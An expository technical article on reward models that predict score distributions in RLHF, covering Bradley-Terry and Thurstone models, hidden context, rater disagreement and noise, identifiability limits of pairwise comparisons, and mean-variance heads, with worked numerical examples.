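# Reward Models That Predict Score Distributions for Language Model Preferences

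## What does it mean for a reward model to predict a distribution of scores?

A reward model is a machine-learning model, usually a fine-tuned language model, that takes a prompt and a response and scores how much people will like the response. Companies use reward models to train chatbots because a good answer is hard to define by rule but fairly easy for a person to recognise. Most reward models give each response a single score. A distributional reward model instead gives a distribution, either a spread of possible scores for each response or a set of different scoring rules for different people.

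Predicting a distribution is useful because readers can disagree about a response. A response that everyone finds passable can get the same single score as one that half its readers love and half resent, although a developer might well want to treat them differently.

### One score per response

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Third, they have the language model write responses, score these with the reward model instead of human raters, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

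The preferences usually come as pairwise comparisons: a rater (a person, or sometimes another model) looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some datasets hold ratings instead, which are absolute scores such as 1 to 5 for helpfulness. A comparison contains no number, so a reward model trained on comparisons needs an assumption that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each response a single score r and sets the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B at

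P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a wide gap gives a probability near 0 or 1.

The scores come from a head, a small output layer on top of the language model. The language model produces a long list of internal numbers for each token in the prompt and response, and in the usual set-up that Lambert describes, the head combines the last token's list into one score. Changing the head to output two numbers, or ten, takes a few lines of code, but it is harder to find labels and a loss that make the extra numbers mean something.

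For the single-score head, the loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the model gives A a 73 percent chance of winning. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a gradient almost three times as large. When 73 of 100 raters pick A, these updates cancel and the gap stays at about 1. Scores of 102 and 101 would fit just as well, since the loss depends only on the difference.

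A gap of 1 therefore means that 73 percent of the choices went to A, but it doesn't show why the other 27 percent went to B. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) assume that every response has one true value, that each rater adds a personal bias to it, and that the rater then picks whichever response comes out higher. If the difference between a rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution, these assumptions lead to the Bradley-Terry formula. But they also point out that the same formula results if the scores are fixed and the comparison itself is random. So an ordinary reward model already assumes a fixed amount of randomness, without specifying where it comes from.

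Louis Thurstone had proposed a Gaussian version in 1927. In each comparison, each response's quality is drawn from a bell curve around its mean, and the response with the higher draw wins. In the simple form that Sun and colleagues give, all the bell curves have the same width, and the predictions differ little from Bradley-Terry once the scores are rescaled. The mean-variance head builds on this version by letting each response's bell curve have its own width, so it can represent how contested a response is as well as how good it is.

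### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) attributes the wider curves of some responses to hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's judgment but is not an input to the reward model. In the paper's example, a company's chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers which responses they find helpful, including whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers come from richer families and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms students who need the grant to afford college.

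Suppose mentioning the grant makes a response 1 point less useful to 80 percent of students and 10 points more useful to the other 20 percent. The mention then adds 1.2 points of usefulness on average. But if each student picks the response that is more useful to them, the response that mentions the grant loses 80 percent of comparisons, and minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives it a score about 1.4 lower than the other response. A score distribution for the grant response should have a large peak slightly below zero and a small one far above it, although comparisons alone may not contain enough information to locate the second peak.

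In the example the hidden context is the student's family income, but Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term more widely. It also covers circumstances known to the rater but missing from the model's input, errors of judgment, and differences in the question that raters were answering. Raters answered two different questions in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, choosing the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The pooled data doesn't show which question a rater was answering, so a model trained on it may predict a wide spread of scores for a helpful answer to a dangerous request, even if all raters would agree about that answer once they knew the question.

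### What a spread can stand for

A wide predicted distribution can have at least three causes, and it matters a good deal which one is at work.

Rater disagreement means stable differences between people in what they prefer. It seems to be common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found diverging preferences on about 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. The raters' agreement was 0.27 and 0.39 respectively, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures probably include some carelessness, because a rater who would have answered differently the next morning looks the same in the data as a rater with different tastes.

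Rater noise is inconsistency within one person's ratings. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, note that a person's preferences can change with mood and context, separately from differences between people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measures this inconsistency by comparing the scores each person gave to similar prompts and counting a conflict when two scores differed by 15 or more points. The median rater had conflicts on more than half of such pairs in the PRISM dataset and on roughly a third in PluriHarms. Some of these conflicts may be sensible, since the prompts were similar but not identical. Still, a few unreliable people cannot explain the conflicts, because the typical rater has them too.

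Noise can also be systematic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions shift a rater's state and bias the labels. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not average out this bias.

Model uncertainty is the reward model's uncertainty due to limited training data. It can be large even when raters agree perfectly. The technical literature calls it epistemic uncertainty and groups disagreement and noise together as aleatoric uncertainty. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, distinguishes the two by whether better data or a better model would reduce the uncertainty.

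*RewardUQ* (2026) compares two well-known techniques for estimating model uncertainty. An ensemble consists of several reward models, or several heads on one language model, trained on the same task from different random starting values. If their scores for a response differ widely, the training data don't clearly determine its score. A Bayesian head represents its weights with a normal distribution instead of a single best set, so uncertainty about the weights makes the score uncertain too. Both kinds of spread should shrink towards zero as the number of training comparisons grows.

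By contrast, Siththaranjan and colleagues, whose design models disagreement, state that their distributions are not meant to capture uncertainty from limited data and that the spread may remain even with infinite data. *RewardUQ* likewise classifies mean-variance heads under aleatoric uncertainty and excludes them from its comparison. The two approaches can also be combined. Lou and colleagues train three models, each with a mean-variance head, and use the discrepancy between them to measure epistemic uncertainty.

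Lou and colleagues concede that the two sources of uncertainty are usually hard to tell apart, and they filter out responses with high uncertainty of either sort. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) interprets the same output distribution in both ways, with its variance as a measure of the model's confidence and its separate peaks as evidence of conflict among raters. That seems to claim too much, because a wide distribution does not show which cause produced it. The causes also need very different remedies. More data helps with model uncertainty, while asking the same rater again helps with noise. Neither resolves stable disagreement among raters, so someone has to decide whose preferences the chatbot should follow.

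### Scores for a response, or scoring rules for people

When a spread reflects disagreement, a model can represent it in two ways. A per-response distribution describes the scores that different raters would give one response, but doesn't track how each of those raters would score other responses. A distribution over reward functions is a weighted set of scoring rules, each giving the scores that one kind of person would assign to every response.

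Suppose people in two towns score the same two answers to a question, X and Y. In the first town, half the people give both answers a 5 and the other half give both a 1, perhaps because both answers are long and only some people like long answers. In the second town, half the people give X a 5 and Y a 1, and the rest do the reverse. Each answer gets half fives and half ones in both towns, so the per-response distributions are identical, even though nobody in the first town prefers either answer and everybody in the second has a strong preference. Two scoring rules, each with a weight of one half, would describe either town exactly.

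Applying every scoring rule to a response gives its per-response distribution. The rules can't be recovered from the per-response distributions, because those don't record which scores came from the same person. Models that predict per-response distributions usually assume that the scores of two responses are independent. Siththaranjan and colleagues train their models this way, and so does *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*. For the two towns, independence would predict that a quarter of the people clearly prefer X, a quarter clearly prefer Y and half are indifferent, which is wrong in both towns.

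Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that the main problem with the per-response approach is that it cannot predict the reward for a particular user, although it can show that a reward is uncertain. That is correct, but Siththaranjan and colleagues had a different goal. They wanted to detect responses where hidden context matters, so that developers could inspect them or train the chatbot to be cautious about them. A spread of scores for each response may be enough for that.

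### Five designs

Five designs recur in the literature. The table gives their outputs and their labels.

| Design | Output | Kind of distribution | Labels it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance head | Centre and width of a bell curve | Per response | Comparisons or ratings, depending on the version |
| Categorical head | A probability for each score on a fixed list | Per response | Comparisons |
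| Quantile regression | The score at each of several percentiles | Per response | Ratings, with comparisons in a supporting role |
| Mixture | A few reward functions with weights | Over reward functions | Comparisons, with or without rater identities |
| Variational latent-user model | A reward function for each point in a space of possible users | Over reward functions | Several comparisons by the same rater |

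A mean-variance head outputs two numbers per response, the centre and the width of a bell curve. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit both numbers from comparisons, while Lou and colleagues fit them to ratings of separate attributes such as helpfulness and coherence.

A categorical head assigns a probability to each score in a fixed, evenly spaced list. Unlike a single bell curve, it can represent a distribution with two peaks, one for people who like the response and one for people who dislike it. Siththaranjan and colleagues train their categorical head on comparisons alone. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also uses comparisons, and optionally adds coarse labels of good, normal or bad.

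Quantile regression estimates the score below which a given share of the ratings fall. Repeating this for many shares gives the approximate shape of the distribution. Dorka's version learns all of these estimates from ratings of attributes. It uses comparisons only to train a small extra network that sets how much each attribute counts for a given prompt.

A mixture assumes that raters fall into a small number of groups, each with its own reward function. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) assigns each rater to a group using all of that rater's comparisons, so it requires data on who gave which answer. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use rater identities and lets the group weights depend on the prompt. Because its training data doesn't link answers from the same person, its groups are, strictly speaking, groups of comparisons, not raters.

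A variational latent-user model replaces the short list of groups with a continuous space of possible users. Poddar and colleagues feed several comparisons by one rater into an encoder, a network that estimates the rater's location in that space. The reward model then scores responses for that location. The estimate is itself a distribution, which is wide when the comparisons leave the rater's preferences unclear. This reintroduces uncertainty that more answers from the same rater can reduce.

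*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a newer design that doesn't fit the table. It obtains a distribution for each response by drawing many sample scores from a diffusion model, a type of network better known for generating images. Training this network requires target scores, which comparisons don't provide. For comparison data, the method makes up targets by placing the preferred and rejected responses on either side of zero with a fixed margin between them, so the designers, not the raters, set the scale of the targets.

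## What can pairwise comparisons reveal about disagreement?

If a company collected unlimited comparisons, each from a different anonymous rater, it could work out exactly what share of raters prefer one response to the other in every pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that these shares are all the preference information in the data, whatever process led to the choices. Anything else a reward model predicts about disagreement has to come from assumptions.

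A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. The average score that raters would give a response and the spread of their scores are not identifiable from anonymous comparisons. Other kinds of labels or some assumptions can make them identifiable, but a better output head or longer training can't.

### What a single score recovers

An ordinary reward model reduces the shares to one score per response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when hidden context affects the choices, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the chance that a random rater prefers a response to a random alternative. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival lower. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give any response any score.

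The proof uses the fact that, when the Bradley-Terry loss is at its minimum, each response's predicted win rates against all its opponents add up to the same total as its actual win rates. If response A has a higher score than response B, then A's predicted chance of winning is higher than B's against every other opponent, and A is predicted to beat B more than half the time. A therefore has the higher predicted total, and because predicted and actual totals match, A also has the higher actual win rate.

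This ranking can differ a lot from a ranking by average score. In an example from the same paper, three groups of raters score three responses, and each rater picks the response they scored higher in each pair.

| | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average score | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

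(Each Borda count includes a comparison of the response with itself, which counts as half a win and doesn't affect the order.) Response a wins 60 percent of its comparisons with b and 60 percent with c. Response b wins only 40 percent against a but 90 percent against c, so its average win rate is higher than a's. A chatbot trained on these counts would learn to write b, although most raters prefer a and a's average score is more than twice b's.

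Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to this example gives scores of about 1.03 for a, 1.17 for b and 0 for c. These scores predict that a beats b 46 percent of the time, but the true figure is 60 percent. No scores can fit all three pairs, because Bradley-Terry odds multiply. If a beats b at odds of 1.5 to 1 and b beats c at 9 to 1, then under the model a should beat c at 13.5 to 1, but the actual odds are 1.5 to 1.

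Under the general condition stated by Pukdee and colleagues, the shares fit a Bradley-Terry model only if each response can be assigned a positive strength so that the odds for every pair equal the ratio of the two strengths. Otherwise, training converges to the closest Bradley-Terry model by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. In their simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted shares was 2.8 percentage points when the condition held and 6.6 when it failed. More data would not eliminate the error when the condition fails.

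Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that one Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of several, so a poor fit to a single model is some evidence of disagreement. But a poor fit can have other causes. Pukdee and colleagues' condition may also fail when someone creates the preferred response by editing the rejected one, even if all raters share the same taste.

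The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the company samples. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, half the raters score three responses 6, 1 and 4, and the other half score them 3, 9 and 4. The first two responses appear equally often. Raising the third response's share of the sample from 2 to 4 percent swaps the Borda ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data.

They looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treating the answer options as responses and estimating each group's scores from how often its members chose them. Changing how often each option appeared could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions, and the top option on 136. On one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When all four options appeared equally often, the Borda count put the third option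 first, although it was not the favourite of Republicans, Democrats or people with neither leaning. "Not at all likely" had the highest average score. The estimated scores depend on a model of how people choose survey answers, so the exact counts are less certain than the general finding that sampling can change the ranking.

Borda count isn't obviously a bad way to combine preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it is equivalent to averaging a response's percentile rank across raters. This gives less weight to extreme scores, which hurts low-income students in the Pell Grant example but could be sensible where a few people hold dangerous extreme preferences. *The Sign Estimator*, a paper on the same problem, is more critical, arguing that the standard approach gives too much influence to weak or uncertain preferences and too little to strong ones.

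Developers could also apply a different voting rule to the same data. The Copeland rule, for instance, counts how many opponents each response beats by majority, and it would rank response a first in the table above. The shares are enough to apply that rule, but not to rank responses by average score.

### Why the average score stays hidden

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two responses and two possible populations. Everyone scores response a at 0. In one population, half the raters score b at 3 and half score it at −1, so b is better by 1 on average. In the other, half score b at 1 and half at −3, so b is worse by 1 on average. In both populations, half the raters prefer a and half prefer b. Any training method would therefore get the same comparison data from both and have to produce the same ranking, which would be wrong for one of them.

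The raters in this proof always choose the response they score higher. Shirali and colleagues show that the ranking by average score can't be learned from anonymous comparisons by less consistent raters either, even though people with a slight preference change their answers more often than people with a strong one. This holds whenever there are at least two types of rater, under any continuous link between scores and choices, including Bradley-Terry.

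The Pell Grant example, where the mention adds 1.2 points on average, shows why. If each student chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula instead of always picking the more useful response, the response that mentions the grant wins about 41.5 percent of comparisons. It would win the same share if every student mildly disliked the mention, valuing it at −0.34. The company therefore can't tell from the comparisons whether the mention slightly bothers everyone or greatly helps a minority.

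Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can consistently estimate, from anonymous comparisons, how much the score gap between two responses varies across raters. M-estimators minimize an average loss over the data, as do most practical methods of training a reward model. This result is a serious problem for distributional reward models, many of which aim to measure that variation.

Even when raters all agree on the scores, comparisons don't determine the scale. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that when the amount of noise varies by prompt, choices identify only the score gap divided by the noise scale. A gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1 gives the better response a 73 percent chance of winning, and so does a gap of 10 with a noise scale of 10. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model avoids this ambiguity by setting the noise scale to 1. A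 mean-variance head doesn't, so it has more numbers to fit from the same win shares.

### Three explanations for an even split

The strength of people's preferences is not the only uncertainty. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) ask whether anonymous comparisons can show that a split comes from stable differences between people. In their model, a rater comparing responses A and B may prefer A, prefer B, or have no preference, perhaps because the two seem tied. A rater with no preference who must choose anyway picks A or B with equal probability.

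Suppose the labels split 50-50. At least three populations fit:

- **Fickle raters:** every rater forms a preference on the spot, and it is equally likely to go either way each time.
- **Two camps:** half the raters always prefer A and half always prefer B.
- **Ties:** every rater thinks the responses are equally good and flips a coin.

The company should treat these populations differently. It could average over the noise of fickle raters, personalize its chatbot for two camps, and stop looking for a winner between tied responses. But with one forced choice per anonymous rater, all three populations produce the same data. Asking more people, or having several different people judge each pair as in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, only measures the 50-50 split more precisely.

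The company could tell the populations apart by asking some raters the same question twice and letting some raters answer "neither".

| Population | Two different raters disagree | One rater gives two different answers | Raters who answer "neither" | Persistent disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fickle raters | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Two camps | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Ties | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 |

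Persistent disagreement (last column) measures how much raters differ in their long-run chance of choosing A. It equals four times the variance of that chance across raters, so it runs from 0 to 1. Saravanan and colleagues show that it can be calculated from repeated labels, as twice the difference between the rate at which different raters disagree and the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer.

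The formula also works for less extreme cases. Suppose half the raters choose A 90 percent of the time and the other half choose it 10 percent of the time. Two different raters still disagree 50 percent of the time. One rater asked twice gives different answers with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent. The difference is 32 percentage points, so persistent disagreement is 0.64.

Repeating a comparison with the same raters can't separate fickle raters from raters who see a tie, since both groups answer at random each time. A "neither" option separates those two groups, but it doesn't distinguish fickle raters from two camps with opposing preferences. The company needs both repeated labels and labels with a "neither" option to tell all three populations apart.

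Anonymous comparisons limit how much persistent disagreement there can be. If a share p of raters choose A, persistent disagreement can be at most 4p(1 − p), and less if some raters have no preference. The limit is 0.84 for a 70-30 split, which rules out very little, and 0.19 for a 95-5 split. A near-unanimous vote is therefore good evidence against deep disagreement about which response is better, but a close vote is only weak evidence for it.

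These results depend on fairly strong assumptions. A rater's two answers must be independent apart from the rater's stable tastes. If people remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, passing whims will look like persistent disagreement. Raters without a preference must also be equally likely to choose either response. If they tend to pick whichever appears first, even the average preference is unreliable. Persistent disagreement can also come from stable differences in how people read the instructions. A rater who answers "neither" may be refusing to choose or unable to compare the responses, rather than reporting a tie.

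Another obstacle is the number of labels needed. In a simulation, Saravanan and colleagues tested a rule that decides whether to average, personalize or ask for more information. With 512 anonymous labels per pair of responses, the rule did about as well as guessing. It became reliable when they added up to 64 repeated pairs of labels and 64 labels with a "neither" option. The simulated raters followed the paper's assumptions exactly, so real ones would probably be harder to classify. At the level of separation used in the simulation, the paper's formal guarantee would require roughly 9,000 repeated pairs of labels to be 95 percent sure about one pair of responses. Such guarantees usually overstate the number needed, but even 64 repeats for every pair of responses would be expensive, so a practical system would have to pool repeats across similar pairs.

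### When scores rise and fall together

The independence assumption behind most per-response models causes a further problem. Suppose half the raters score response a at 10 and response b at 9, while the other half score a at 1 and b at 0. Everyone prefers a. The distribution for a is half tens and half ones, and the distribution for b is half nines and half zeros. Drawing one score from each distribution independently gives four equally likely results:

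| Score for a | Score for b | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | a |
| 10 | 0 | a |
| 1 | 0 | a |
| 1 | 9 | b |

So response a wins only 75 percent of the time. The last row pairs a harsh rater's score for a with a generous rater's score for b, but in a real comparison the same person judges both responses. A model could therefore predict exactly the right distribution for each response and still be wrong about a comparison on which all raters agree.

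In practice, training would avoid this error by distorting the distributions, because it pushes the predicted win probabilities towards the observed shares. To predict that a almost always wins, the model has to make the two distributions barely overlap, for example by placing a near 10 and b near 9 with hardly any spread. It then predicts the choices correctly, but its distributions do not show that half the raters gave both responses very low scores.

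A model can also assign the spread to the wrong response. If everyone scores another response, c, at 5, the generous half of the raters prefer a and b to c, and the harsh half prefer c to both. A model with independent draws can match these preference shares by giving a and b narrow distributions close together and giving c two peaks, one far above them and one far below. It would then mark c as the contested response, even though c is the only one that all raters scored the same.

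Comparisons can't show that this is a mistake. Subtracting 9 from every score given by the generous half changes none of their choices, since the gaps between their scores stay the same. Afterward, everyone scores a at 1 and b at 0, while c gets −4 from half the raters and 5 from the other half. Even a complete record of who chose what would fit both sets of scores. How much raters differ over the gap between two responses is well defined, but the spread of scores for a single response depends on where each rater's zero point is. Many responses on which raters agree can help if developers are willing to treat those responses as fixed reference points.

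A model could estimate the correlation between responses' scores. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information for this, but choices of the best of three responses do. If two responses' scores follow bell curves, a strong positive correlation makes the gap between the scores less variable, but so do narrower curves. We can't tell which is responsible from the share of raters who prefer one response.

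### Labels and assumptions that would help

Best-of-three choices can also help recover the different scoring rules in a population. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes that each rater's score is a weighted sum of known features of the response, such as relevance and style, and that the weights differ between raters. The paper first shows that one pairwise comparison per rater cannot identify how the weights are distributed. For example, if half the raters have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, every pair of responses splits the raters 50-50, whatever the weights are.

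Suppose the only feature is length, with values of −1, 0 and 1 for a short, a medium and a long answer. Half the raters score each answer by multiplying its length value by 2, and the other half multiply it by −2. Each of the three pairs splits 50-50, as it would if nobody cared about length. But if raters choose the best of all three under the same kind of choice model, only about 12 percent pick the medium answer, compared with 33 percent if nobody cared. The medium answer is a compromise that few raters like best, which the pairwise comparisons don't reveal.

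Chidambaram and colleagues then apply a 2012 theorem from econometrics to show that one best-of-three choice per rater is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited raters. The theorem has several conditions:

- The features must vary freely across responses, including around zero.
- The responses shown to a rater must be unrelated to the rater's tastes.
- Extreme weights must be rare enough, which holds for most common distributions.

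The weighted-sum assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy, because a reward model has to learn its features, and those features may not match what raters care about. Chidambaram and colleagues leave open the question of more general reward functions.

Their experiment suggests that identification in theory doesn't guarantee good results with limited data. They simulated raters who each had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites, and had each rater make one choice between short phrases describing personality traits. They then trained a separate language model for each type of rater that their method found. For the two opposite personalities, the best-matching models predicted choices with 52 and 55 percent accuracy after training on pairs, and 58 percent for both after training on best-of-three choices. For the third personality, accuracy fell from 65 to 63 percent.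 Models trained with the true personality labels reached 71 to 77 percent.

Another solution is to record which comparisons came from the same rater. Enough varied comparisons from one person determine that person's weights. But the number needed grows with the number of features, and Chidambaram and colleagues expect that collecting enough from each person would be impractical for realistic reward models.

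Shirali and colleagues ask for much less: two labels from each person, which may concern different prompts. They train a model to predict the chance that one person makes a given pair of choices, then apply it to the case where both questions are the same. This gives an estimate of how often a rater would choose the same response twice, without actually repeating the question. Their formula for the variation in the score gap across raters is

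variance of the gap ≈ (J − p²) / s²,

where J is the chance that one rater picks the response both times, p is the share of all raters who pick it, and s is the slope of the logistic function at the average gap. The numerator is the variance in raters' chances of picking the response, or a quarter of the persistent disagreement defined above. Dividing by s² converts it to the scale of the scores.

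The conversion can be quite inaccurate when preferences are strong. In the earlier example, half the raters choose A 90 percent of the time and half choose it 10 percent of the time. J is then 0.41, p is 0.5 and s is 0.25, so the formula gives a variance of 2.56. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those raters have score gaps of 2.2 and −2.2, so the true variance is 4.8. The formula's result is above zero, which correctly indicates disagreement, but it is only about half the true variance.

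If the company can get a label from every type of rater on each pair, it can recover the ranking by average score exactly. When the types are equally common and follow the Bradley-Terry model, it can do this by keeping only the pairs on which all types agree. Among these pairs, the log odds that one response wins equal the sum of the types' score gaps, so dividing by the number of types gives the average gap. Shirali and colleagues tested this with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The standard method, which trains reward models on anonymous labels and has no such guarantee, still ranked 89.6 percent of test pairs in the same order as the average score. Reward models trained on unanimous labels did so for 93.9 percent.

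Ratings can also be used to estimate the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary least-squares regression on raters' scores converges to the average score of each response. Enough ratings of one response would also show the shape of its score distribution. However, this assumes that raters use the scale in the same way. A generous rater and a harsh rater with identical preferences would appear to disagree about every response, and nobody could correct for this unless the dataset recorded who gave each rating.

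Developers who have only anonymous comparisons must make assumptions about how scores vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by average score if the variation around each average is independent and identically distributed across responses, under a mild condition on its shape. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly requires the noise to be unrelated to the prompt and the responses, but leaves its shape unknown. Both assumptions help to recover the average by ruling out the possibility that some responses are more contested than others. A mean-variance head allows for that possibility, but assumes instead that scores are normally distributed and independent.

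## How does a model learn a mean and a variance from comparisons?

A mean-variance head predicts a bell curve of scores for each response, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and learns both from raters' choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues train it with a formula for the probability that a response wins, and later versions modify that formula.

### From two bell curves to one probability

Siththaranjan and colleagues replace the language model's usual output layer with a linear layer that has two outputs. The first is the mean. The second, f, can be any number, but a standard deviation must be positive, so they convert f with the softplus function, σ = log(1 + exp(f)). For example, f = −0.43 gives σ = 0.5, and f = 1.85 gives σ = 2.

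To predict a comparison between responses a and b, the model treats each score as a random draw from that response's bell curve and assumes that the draws are independent. The difference between the draws then also follows a bell curve, with mean μa − μb and variance σa² + σb². Response a wins when the difference is above zero, so

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μa − μb) / √(σa² + σb²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. As with Bradley-Terry, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If all responses had the same σ, this would be Thurstone's simple model.

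The table shows an example with μa = 1, μb = 0 and σb = 0.5.

| | σa = 0.5 | σa = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that a wins | 92% | 69% |
| Loss if the rater picks a | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Loss if the rater picks b | 2.54 | 1.16 |
| 1% quantile of a | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| 1% quantile of b | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Widening a's curve raises the loss slightly when a rater picks a and lowers it a lot when a rater picks b. Of the two values in the table, σa = 2 gives the lower average loss if fewer than about 82 percent of raters pick a.

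The last two rows matter to developers who want a cautious chatbot. The 1 percent quantile is the score that only 1 percent of draws fall below, or μ − 2.33σ. With σa = 2, b ranks first by this quantile, although a has the higher mean and wins most comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt asking for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Their model gives the compliant response a higher mean than the refusal but also a larger variance, so the refusal has the higher 1 percent quantile.

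The same rule would hurt the low-income students in the Pell Grant example. The response that mentions the grant is more useful on average but usually loses. Because a bell curve is symmetric about its mean, the model can predict those losses only by giving that response the lower mean. A wide curve would correctly show that students disagree, but a developer who ranked responses by a low quantile would then rank this one even lower.

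### Where the variance signal comes from

The variances affect how confident a prediction is, but not which response it favours. If μa is greater than μb, the fraction inside Φ is positive and the model gives response a more than a 50 percent chance of being preferred, however wide the curves are. The predicted majorities therefore can't form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training*, use the same formula to score images and videos, and they work out its gradients. Let m be the mean of the chosen response minus the mean of the rejected one, let S be the sum of the two variances, and let q be m/√S. The derivative of the loss with respect to either variance is

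(φ(q) / Φ(q)) × m / (2S^1.5),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Every part of this is positive except possibly m. If the model ranked the pair correctly, m is positive and training reduces both variances. If it ranked the pair wrongly, m is negative and training increases them.

In the example with both standard deviations at 0.5, the derivative is 0.23 when the rater picks a and −2.64 when the rater picks b. So each choice of b widens the curves almost twelve times as strongly as each choice of a narrows them. The effects cancel when 92 percent of raters pick a, the share the model predicts.

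Training adjusts the means in response to the same errors as the variances, so the result is ambiguous. If only 69 percent of raters pick a, the model could widen a's curve to σa = 2, or keep both widths the same and reduce the gap between the means from 1 to 0.34. Both changes predict 69 percent, so the comparison data for this pair fit them equally well. The derivative is also the same for both variances, so a single pair can't show which response is contested.

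When the two means are equal, m is zero and a comparison has no immediate effect on the variances. But this is when a developer would most like to know whether raters are evenly split because they disagree strongly or because they hardly care.

Another ambiguity affects the whole dataset. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the predicted preferences stay the same if we add a constant to every mean, or multiply every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. A standard deviation is therefore only informative relative to the other numbers the model predicts.

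### More unknowns than win rates

Raters would have to compare at least four responses to a prompt before the data could determine the variances. A model of n responses has n means and n standard deviations. Shifting or rescaling all the scores together leaves the win rates unchanged, so 2n − 2 free parameters remain. Unlimited comparisons would supply one win rate for each pair, or n(n − 1)/2 in total, which is fewer than the number of free parameters when n is two or three.

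| Responses to the prompt | Free parameters | Win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |

Determining each response's mean and variance from win rates alone requires at least four responses to the same prompt, and raters would have to compare all six pairs often enough to measure each win rate. Most preference datasets have two responses per prompt, so they supply only one win rate per prompt, however many raters there are.

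Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee a perfect fit either. In the earlier three-response example, a beats both b and c 60 percent of the time, and b beats c 90 percent of the time. A Bradley-Terry model ranks b first. A mean-variance model can do better with these values:

| | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Response a | 3 | 10 |
| Response b | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Response c | 0 | 0.5 |

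The model then predicts that a beats b 58 percent of the time and c 62 percent of the time, and that b beats c 90 percent of the time. It ranks a first, as the majority does, and correctly identifies a as the contested response.

However, no finite values reproduce the three win rates exactly. The fit keeps improving as a's curve gets wider and its mean rises in proportion, so training would keep widening the curve until something else stopped it. The true standard deviation of a's scores is about 8 times that of b's, but the fitted ratio could be 20 or 200. The model correctly identifies which response is contested, but the size of the spread it learns is largely arbitrary.

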